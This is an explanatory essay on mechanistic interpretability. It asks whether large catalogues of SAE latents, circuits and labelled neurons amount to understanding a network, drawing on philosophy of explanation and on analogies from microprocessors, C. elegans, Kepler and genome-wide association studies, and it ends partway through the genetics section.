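# Do counts of features, circuits and labelled neurons measure understanding of neural networks?

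## What gets counted inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Engineers choose a network's general shape, and a training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Since 2023, a large share of this work has gone into catalogues of the parts found in a network, usually with a short description of each. The longest catalogues have tens of millions of entries.

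In October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the startup Goodfire, that roughly nine in ten neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The same month, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models, a remark that *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed from MIT Technology Review. Both could be right, because Cammarata was estimating how many parts have a recognisable job, while Hilton was estimating how much of the computation anyone can account for. It is much less clear whether a high count of recognisable parts is evidence that people can explain what the network does with them. Judging that requires knowing what the parts are and where the totals come from.

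### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

One example of a neural network is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through 36 layers in turn. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations, and they depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same.

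A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time and contains the neurons, 12,288 per layer in Qwen3-8B. A single neuron does very little. It computes one number from the residual stream, its activation, and then, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, adds that number times one fixed vector to the stream:

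h ← h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here h is the residual stream, a₁ is the activation of the first neuron, w₁ is that neuron's output vector, and so on through the layer. Training fixes the output vectors, so only the activations vary between texts.

In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of h, one of which first goes through a function that stays close to zero for negative values. The product can be positive or negative, so a neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions, w and −w, on quite different inputs. Cammarata's estimate is about "poles". *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), explains a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons (36 layers of 12,288) and therefore 884,736 poles.

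### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early on, researchers tried to catalogue networks neuron by neuron, writing down what each one responds to. They found that some neurons, which they call polysemantic, respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image-recognition network Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An accurate label for that neuron would have to be a list, and someone who saw the neuron fire would not know which item on the list was responsible.

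One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which in practice means a particular pattern across many neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but far more if the directions can overlap slightly.

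Suppose a toy network represents three features with two neurons, using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). When only the first feature is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). Taking the dot product of these activations with each direction gives 1, −½ and −½, and discarding the negative values leaves only the correct feature. When the first two features are present, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the same procedure finds the right features at half their strength. When all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time. The drawback is that each neuron takes part in several features, so it looks polysemantic to anyone who studies it alone.

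Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens. Its average loss, a measure of how far off the predictions are, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours a neuron that fires for both. Cammarata, who worked on the early vision examples, now thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation for them.

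The number of neurons that look polysemantic also depends on whether one examines their inputs or their outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by these inputs, but a count based on outputs would give it a single function, because in both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John".

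### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, a list of neurons is the wrong list, and researchers need some way of finding the directions. Since 2023 their usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second model, which they train on recorded activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used:

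x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector x holds the activations on some token, dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that direction is present, and b is a constant offset. The SAE computes all the strengths in one step:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Wₑ is a matrix of weights and bₑ another offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where x̂ stands for the right-hand side of the first equation:

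L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the use of the dictionary, and the researcher picks the number λ to set how much error to accept in exchange for using fewer directions. The second term is needed because, when a dictionary has more directions than x has dimensions, there are in general infinitely many ways to write x as a combination of them. The penalty favours combinations that use few. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion such vectors from a model with one layer and 512 neurons.

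The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the directions that should be there. According to *ScopeSAE* (2026), which reviews the later designs, the TopK variant drops the penalty, keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active directions directly.

One entry of the dictionary, the direction dᵢ together with its strength fᵢ, is a latent. Bricken and colleagues call these entries features, as many papers do, but it helps to keep the two words apart. The loss rewards accurate and short reconstructions, and no term in it depends on whether the original network uses dᵢ, so a latent may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they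 thought that finding similar features in different models supported the first view.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, such as neurons or latents, and their connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. For example, in a model that can name the capital of the state a given city is in, researchers have found small sets of neurons that encode the step from the city to its state. A circuit of about a hundred neurons is enough to control whether a model writes a singular or plural verb. Circuits are hard to count because almost every part of a network has some connection to many others, and researchers must decide how weak a connection has to be before they leave it out.

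A part of a network can be active during a behaviour even if the behaviour does not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an internal activation and observing what the network then does. They have three main ways to intervene.

Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, leaving one always-on block per layer untouched. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

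Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. For example, if copying an activation from the run on "The capital of Italy is" into the run on "The capital of France is" changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carried information about the country.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the residual stream as the network runs. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection for Qwen3-8B, steers with the output vectors of single neurons. When neuron 271 of layer 7 is steered upwards, the model answers "Who are you?" by saying it is a smallpox virus.

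### How the catalogues grew

In 2023 OpenAI produced the first large catalogue of a language model by having GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Cammarata had started the project, and the labels varied a good deal in quality. That October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their dictionaries for the one-layer model. In 2024 both companies moved to models that people were using. Anthropic published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI published one for GPT-4.

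Open releases followed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope as the first large open suite, with SAEs for all layers and sublayers of the Gemma 2 models, and lists Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope among its successors. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3 and adds transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a block's output from its input (*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, 2025). *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models.

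| Catalogue | Count | What one unit is | What fixed the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL (2023) | 307,200 | a neuron with a label | the model's architecture: 48 layers of 6,400 neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model (2023) | 512 to 131,072, depending on the dictionary | a latent | the researchers, at 1 to 256 times the number of neurons |
| Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | a latent | the researchers |
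| OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million | a latent | the researchers |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | more than 30 million | a latent in one of several hundred dictionaries | the researchers |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | over 1 trillion | a trained parameter | the researchers |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-8B only (2026) | 2,359,296 at each of two sparsity settings | a latent | the researchers, at 16 times the width of the residual stream in each layer |
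| *Neuron Persona Library*, Qwen3-8B | 884,736 | a neuron pushed one way, with the model's reply | the architecture: 442,368 neurons, two directions each |

The trillion in the table can't be compared directly with the other figures because it is the number of parameters Google DeepMind (2025) reported training. Each latent has thousands of parameters, with one weight for each number in the SAE's input and one for each number in its output. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, that is a little over 8,000 parameters per latent, so a trillion parameters would make about 120 million latents. The conversion is rough because Gemma 3's streams come in several widths and some of the dictionaries span more than one layer.

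The other large totals do count latents, but whoever trains an SAE chooses the number of latents, or dictionary entries, before training starts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with as few as 512 entries and as many as 131,072 on the same 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. Some latents can stop activating altogether during training, which leaves part of the dictionary unused. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these latents so that they would pick up activations that the dictionary was reconstructing poorly. Researchers have to examine a dictionary to find out how many of its latents stay in use and how many make sense to a reader.

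*Qwen-Scope* shows the same thing on a larger scale. It has two sets of SAEs for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. One has 32,768 latents in each layer and the other has 131,072, to capture finer-grained features. Over 48 layers, that gives about 1.6 million or about 6.3 million latents for the same network. Adding up latents across the suite makes the problem worse, because most of its models have two dictionaries per layer that differ only in whether 50 or 100 latents may be active at once. Gemma Scope's developers likewise warned that many of its 30 million latents probably overlap. Even a suite with a dictionary for every layer may leave out some activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen-Scope filters out activations of very large magnitude, without giving the exact threshold, and that the Gemma and Llama suites skip the tokens that mark the start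 and end of a text.

Neuron counts avoid this difficulty because researchers who study Qwen3-8B don't choose how many neurons it has. But the counts don't show how much a catalogue entry tells us about a neuron. The *Neuron Persona Library* has an entry for every neuron in the model, pushed up and pushed down, and in 34,220 of the replies, just under 4%, the model called itself someone or something other than an AI. Each entry records only how the push affects the model's answer to one question, "Who are you?", and the push may be far stronger than anything the neuron produces in ordinary use. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote the labels, and no human has checked them.

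In late 2026 some researchers, including some at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme, went back to studying neurons. For Qwen3-8B, switching from one *Qwen-Scope* dictionary per layer to the model's own neurons cuts the number of entries from about 2.4 million to 442,368, but the switch itself doesn't change what anyone knows about the model.

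## What an explanation must do that a list does not

Judging whether a different catalogue would change what anyone knows about a network requires a definition of understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. The reference to mechanisms matters because people can often predict or control a system without knowing how it works.

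### Describing, predicting, controlling and explaining

Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". Researchers find a neuron that is active after plural nouns and label it "plural nouns". If the label is accurate, they have described the neuron.

They then notice that when the neuron is active just before the verb, the model almost always writes "are". They can now predict the verb, but the neuron may have nothing to do with choosing it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard example of how prediction differs from explanation. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm but does not help explain it.

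Next, the researchers force the neuron's activation up while the model reads "The key to the cabinet", and the model writes "are". That gives them some control over the verb, but they still don't know how the model gets the verb right when nobody interferes, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works without showing how.

An explanation would include how the model picks out "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject, how it carries the number of that noun forward to the verb, and how the neuron then makes "are" more likely. Someone who knew this could predict what the model would do with untested sentences. If the model followed the nearest noun, for instance, it would get the verb right after "The keys to the cabinets" and wrong after "The keys to the cabinet". The label "plural nouns" could be accurate whether the model followed the subject or the nearest noun.

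### Woodward's what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation around this ability to work out what would happen in other cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention here is a manipulation that can affect E only through C, as in a randomised experiment. To explain the value of E, we need a causal generalisation, E = f(C), and the actual value of C. Together they give the actual value of E and the values it would have had if C had been different.

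This requirement excludes irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

Explanations also differ in the range of changes over which they hold. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force F of a spring stretched by a distance X, but it stops holding when the spring stretches too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range. Claims about neurons have limits too. Raising the "plural nouns" neuron's activation might produce "are" in short statements but have no effect in questions, and researchers who tested only short statements would not know this.

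Some philosophers object that Woodward's account implies the most detailed explanation is always best, because more detail answers more what-if questions. This problem is serious for neural networks, because anyone who has the weights can answer any what-if question about the network by changing activations and running it again. But few people would say that downloading the weights of Qwen3-8B is enough to understand it.

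### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the full record of a network's computation on an input its "straightforward explanation". They accept that this record is accurate, causal and testable, but still count it as a poor explanation because it is no shorter than the computation itself and yields no new predictions.

Their alternative is a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they collect from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They rank three highest. One is simplicity. Another is fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. The third is being hard to vary, which they define with the function

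hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation E. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise this value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that SAEs meet the standard. Some latents are active but have little effect on the network's output, so one could change their strengths in the explanation at almost no cost. Researchers also enlarge their dictionaries without a clear reason for the new size.

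Another virtue on their list, co-explanation, bears most directly on catalogues. It measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations x₁ to xₙ together than one at a time:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

If each entry in a catalogue accounts only for its own observations, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the score is log 1 = 0. Adding a million more such entries leaves it at zero. The score rises only when the explanation connects observations, as a rule about subjects and verbs connects thousands of sentences.

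Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grade the main methods against their list, using their own judgement and a written rubric. SAEs and circuits both get the lowest mark for unifying different observations and for appealing to general laws. They wonder whether counting and sorting a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. The method they favour, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher bound with less computation, but nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

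### Sketches, possible mechanisms and actual mechanisms

An account of a mechanism can fall short by having gaps or by describing the wrong mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls an account with gaps a mechanism sketch. He warns that words such as "encode", "represent" and "process" can hide the gaps, because they name a step without explaining how it happens. "This neuron encodes plurality" is a sketch until someone can describe what the rest of the network does with the neuron's activation.

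A how-possibly account describes a mechanism that would produce the behaviour if it existed, while a how-actually account describes the parts, activities and organisation that do produce it. Craver's main example is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the impulse in a squid's nerve fibre very well. They pictured "activation particles" moving inside the cell membrane, but these particles do not exist, and Hodgkin and Huxley denied that they had explained the impulse. The real parts are ion channels, proteins that open and close to let charged atoms through. Biologists became convinced of the channels because they could detect them with several independent techniques and change the impulse by interfering with them. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, and they would give the 1952 equations more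 credit than Craver does.

Interpretability researchers have already run into the problem of rival mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall that two teams analysed the same model trained on the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations that each seemed valid. At least one of these was only a how-possibly account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's own.

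### Four premises between a count and an explanation

With these standards, it is possible to write out what someone has to believe in order to treat a high count of features, circuits or labelled neurons as evidence of understanding. There are four premises:

1. **Each entry is true of its part.** If the label is "plural nouns", the part is active on plural nouns and on little else. Plural nouns that leave it inactive, or many other inputs that activate it, would refute this.
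2. **The entries are facts about the network, and not about the method or the data.** It would count against this if the same method produced equally convincing entries for a network with random weights, or a very different list each time someone ran it on the same network.
3. **The entries combine into an account of behaviour.** This would be false if people who had all the relevant entries still could not work out what the network would do when someone changed its input or its activations.
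4. **The entries cover enough of the network.** This fails if the catalogued parts, left to run on their own, cannot produce the behaviour, or if they account for only a small share of it.

A catalogue can satisfy some of the premises and fail others. A label can be accurate for a latent that the network does not use, and a set of real, accurately labelled parts can leave out most of what matters. Findings can also be real but not combined into an explanation, as when geneticists find many real links between variants and traits but cannot say how the variants act.

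The third premise is the most demanding. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a pile of sand with a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, wherever they lie. Explaining how the clock keeps time requires knowing how its parts fit together and in what order they move. Counting entries treats a network like the pile of sand. If networks are more like clocks, doubling the number of entries might not bring anyone closer to an explanation.

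### The radio, the microprocessor and the worm

With a partial catalogue, it is hard to tell whether people fail to explain a system because entries are missing or because the entries don't combine into an explanation. This is easier to test on systems whose parts are all known, because no entries are missing.

The simplest case is a thought experiment in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, by the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002). Biologists try to use the methods of their field to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many identical radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds that the music stops without a certain wire, and the long metal object it leads to (the aerial) is named the Most Important Component. Eventually they catalogue every component, every connection and the effect of every removal.

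Lazebnik thought this catalogue would sometimes be enough. If one component has burnt out, the biologists can see that it looks different and replace it. But if several adjustable components are out of tune, the biologists can't tell from their appearance or connections, so they can't fix the radio. An engineer could, because a circuit diagram gives the quantities that matter, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, in a notation that allows calculation. Unlike the biologists, neural network researchers have the exact value of every weight, but the labels in their catalogues are mostly in words. The label "plural nouns" doesn't specify how strongly the neuron pushes towards "are" or how much of an opposing push would cancel it.

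Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned Lazebnik's idea into an experiment. They studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its roughly 3,500 transistors and their connections, so it could be simulated exactly. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, and analysed the activity of the transistors as neuroscientists would analyse a brain. Engineers know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results.

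They first disabled each transistor in turn, by fixing it in the "on" state, and recorded which games still drew a first frame. Disabling a transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200, just one in 186, and none in 1,565. A catalogue of these results would list Donkey Kong transistors, and each entry would report a real effect, but no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. The transistors form small general-purpose circuits, such as adders, and a game fails if it needs one that is broken.

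Their other analyses had similar results. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, though none of the five they present was directly involved in setting it. A method for inferring influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing memory. Those matches were correct but did little to explain how the chip processes information.

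Electrical engineering students learn a different kind of account. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers. Those circuits are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. This account is far shorter than a list of transistors, and most of it does not mention individual transistors.

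The experiment is strong evidence that complete data and accurate individual findings are not enough to explain a system. It does not show that better methods would fail. Jonas and Kording thought the results would have been more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for adders. Interpretability researchers can and often do design inputs that require one particular skill. A processor is also an awkward comparison, because the games are programs in memory, not part of the chip, whereas what a language model has learned is in its weights.

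The nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a test case. It has only 302 neurons, and in 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring, the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). Thirty-eight years later, Emmons wrote that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour were still incompletely described and that the functions of many of its neurons were unknown (Emmons, 2024, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*).

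Part of the reason is that the map had a gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord and did not record the type of signal each synapse carries, so a reader could not tell whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The worm is therefore weaker evidence than the chip that true entries may not combine, but better evidence that a list can be complete for one kind of part and still omit much of what produces the behaviour. However, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites experiments in which the wiring did predict patterns of activity across the brain, especially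 around highly connected neurons.

### The case for cataloguing first

Supporters of catalogues can answer that explanations have to start from something. Jonas and Kording needed the map of the chip before they could simulate it, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a wiring diagram as probably necessary, even if not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that sciences often begin by cataloguing things, such as rocks, and ask only that the cataloguing eventually lead to a theory.

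Astronomy is the best-known example. In the late sixteenth century Tycho Brahe spent about twenty years recording the positions of the planets, without a telescope, to within roughly two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. Johannes Kepler, who took over the records after Brahe's death in 1601, tried to fit a circular orbit to Mars and was left with an error of eight arcminutes. With less accurate records he could have put this down to faulty measurement. Instead he gave up the circle. In 1609 he published the laws that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A third law followed in 1619:

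T² = a³

T is the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's. For Mars, a is 1.524, which gives the correct T of 1.88 years.

Kepler replaced long tables with a few numbers per planet, found one rule that covered all the planets, and could calculate positions nobody had recorded. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, he added simplicity, co-explanation and fruitfulness. By Craver's standard his laws were still a description, because they did not include what makes the planets move. Isaac Newton supplied the cause, gravitation, in 1687. The third law follows from it in the form T² = 4π²a³/(GM), where M is the mass of the Sun and G is a constant. With this version we can answer a what-if question that we could not answer with Kepler's. If the Sun were four times as heavy, a planet at the same distance would go round in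 half the time.

Brahe's catalogue came before Kepler's explanation, which depended on its accuracy. Brahe believed that the Sun went round the Earth, but Kepler could still use his records because they were angles and dates, which were correct whether the Sun or the Earth moved. The entries of an SAE depend more on theory. They come from the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, and they change with the size of the dictionary. If that assumption is wrong, a later theorist may not be able to build on them as Kepler built on Brahe's records.

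### Networks that may have no short explanation

Kepler also had the advantage that planetary orbits are simple. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a trained network may have no comparably short description. They contrast noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and they think none exists. Whichever few rules a player starts with, learning the many others would still improve their play a good deal. A network that plays Go well has to contain all that detail.

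The same should hold for networks that deal with the everyday world, because most of what they learn consists of particular facts. No general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. But fewer than a hundred lines of code can define such a network and its training. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people should try to understand the architecture, the objective and the learning rule instead of the finished weights.

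They present this as a conjecture. They allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and they propose testing it by whether people can use it to write a powerful network by hand, without training. They also suggest that a future AI might understand a network that no human could.

If they are right, a catalogue's length is not a flaw, since any accurate description of the whole network would be long. Their argument is weaker when applied to explanations of particular behaviours. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory much without losing numbers, but a few sentences can explain how to look one up. Similarly, how a model finds the subject of a sentence might have a short explanation even if its knowledge of balloons does not. That depends on how separate procedures and facts are in a trained network. A total of 34 million latents does not show this,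 because a latent for a fact and a latent for a step in a procedure each add one to the total.

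## Genetics, where discovery ran ahead of mechanism

For almost twenty years, geneticists have worked with long catalogues of places where people's DNA differs and the diseases or other traits that go with each difference. Other teams have reproduced thousands of these findings, so most of the well-supported entries are true, but geneticists have been far slower to work out how the differences produce the traits. Genetics is therefore a test of how much people can do with many true findings that they cannot yet explain.

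A human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion DNA letters, and each person has two copies, one from each parent. Around 1.5% of the genome codes for proteins, in roughly 20,000 genes. Some of the rest controls how active each gene is in each type of cell. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. Most catalogued variants are single-letter differences, such as a C in some people and a T in others.

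### Cheap sequencing and a million associations

Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, and around $500 by 2022, a fall by a factor of about 190,000. If the cost had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would still have been about $70,000 in 2022. Much of the difference dates from 2008, when laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. At least one company, Ultima Genomics, has since advertised genome sequencing for $80.

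The figures up to 2022 come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked spending at the sequencing centres it funded. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, they include labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing. They exclude all later work, such as identifying a person's variants and interpreting them. The curve therefore records how cheap it became to read DNA and doesn't include the cost of understanding it.

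The number of findings also grew. The GWAS Catalog, a public database run by NHGRI and the European Bioinformatics Institute, lists associations between variants and traits. It had 33,004 associations when Wangler, Hu and Shulman (2017) reviewed the field in *Drosophila and genome-wide association studies*, and 71,673 by September 2018, according to *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog of published genome-wide association studies*. Cerezo, Sollis and colleagues (2024), in *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*, reported 625,113 as of July 2024. The total had passed one million by November 2025, according to the Catalog's *Changes to associations tsv download file* (2025).

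Part of this growth came from measuring more traits. In 2023, 82% of the studies that Cerezo and colleagues added were about the levels of particular proteins, fats or other molecules, and a single publication can contain thousands of such studies. They added about 3,900 studies a month in early 2024, up from 92 a month in early 2020, while the number of associations they added per month rose only 2.6-fold. Counting studies therefore makes the field appear to have sped up far more than counting associations does.

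### One test for every variant

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, searches the genome for variants that are more common in people with a given trait. Suppose researchers recruit 10,000 people with a disease and 10,000 without it. A chip reads several hundred thousand variants in each person's DNA, and software fills in millions more by comparing them with fully sequenced genomes. The researchers then test each variant separately.

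Everyone has two copies of the genome, so a group of 10,000 people has 20,000 letters at any one position. Suppose T makes up 33% of these letters in people with the disease and 30% in the others. If T had nothing to do with the disease, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in ten billion tests. With 1,000 people per group, it would arise about once in 25 tests, which is why geneticists have built ever larger studies. The effect is small, since the odds of having T rather than the other letter are only 1.15 times as high in people with the disease. Effects of this size are typical of GWAS variants, whose odds ratios are often below 1.2 and seldom above 1.4, according to Do, Shearer and colleagues (2017) in *Genetic–epigenetic interactions in cis*.

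For a trait like height, which everyone has to some degree, researchers fit a line instead:

height = a + b × g

Here g is the number of copies of one letter a person has (0, 1 or 2), and b is the difference in height that goes with each copy. The test is whether b differs from zero by more than chance would produce.

A researcher who ran a million tests and accepted every result with a probability below 0.05 would get about 50,000 false hits. To keep the chance of even one false hit at about 5%, geneticists divide 0.05 by the number of tests. Common variants amount to roughly a million independent tests, which gives the usual threshold:

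0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

The right significance threshold depends on how many variants a study covers. *Quantifying the mapping precision of genome-wide association studies using whole-genome sequencing data* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) reported simulations of traits with no genetic cause. With full sequence data, a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ gave a 34% chance of at least one false hit, and the paper recommended 5 × 10⁻⁹ for studies that include rare variants. The GWAS Catalog accepts associations with p-values below 10⁻⁵, a level that about ten variants in a million would reach by chance. Its total of a million associations therefore includes some that don't meet the stricter standard.

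A low probability rules out chance but not every other explanation. In one thought experiment, researchers in a city with Chinese and European residents look for genes that affect chopstick use. They would find thousands, because any variant more common in people of Chinese descent would be correlated with chopstick use. Researchers try to prevent this by comparing people of similar ancestry and adjusting for any remaining differences.

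### Why neighbouring variants share a signal

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to stay together over many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. This correlation makes a GWAS affordable, because a chip that reads one variant also gives information about its neighbours. Spain and Barrett (2015) point out in *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* that the correlation also means the variant with the strongest signal may have no effect on the trait itself and only be a neighbour of one that does.

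If r is the correlation between a harmless marker and the causal variant, the share of the trait's variation that each accounts for is related by

q²(marker) = r² × q²(causal)

The strength of the signal depends on this share multiplied by the number of people in the study. With r² = 0.8, a marker in a study of 125,000 people gives about as strong a signal as the causal variant would in a study of 100,000. So neighbouring variants can all pass the threshold, and chance partly determines which one gives the strongest signal.

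To find out how often the causal variant has the strongest signal, Wu and colleagues took real genomes from 3,642 people, picked a variant at random, simulated a trait that depended on it and ran a GWAS. They repeated this 50,000 times for common variants. Even with every variant in the data, a very common causal variant had the strongest signal only about 30 to 40% of the time. A GWAS is much more reliable at finding the region that contains the causal variant. Wu and colleagues predicted that at least 80% of the common variants reported in published studies lie within 33,500 letters of the causal one.

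### What a hit leaves open

Once researchers have a hit, they still need to find the causal variant, the gene it acts on and the cell type in which it acts, and to work out whether it makes that gene more or less active. Do and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the strongest signals lie outside protein-coding sequence. Most of the causal variants therefore probably affect how active a gene is, and that gene may be far away. Much of the work would be easy if most of them changed proteins, because the altered protein would identify the gene.

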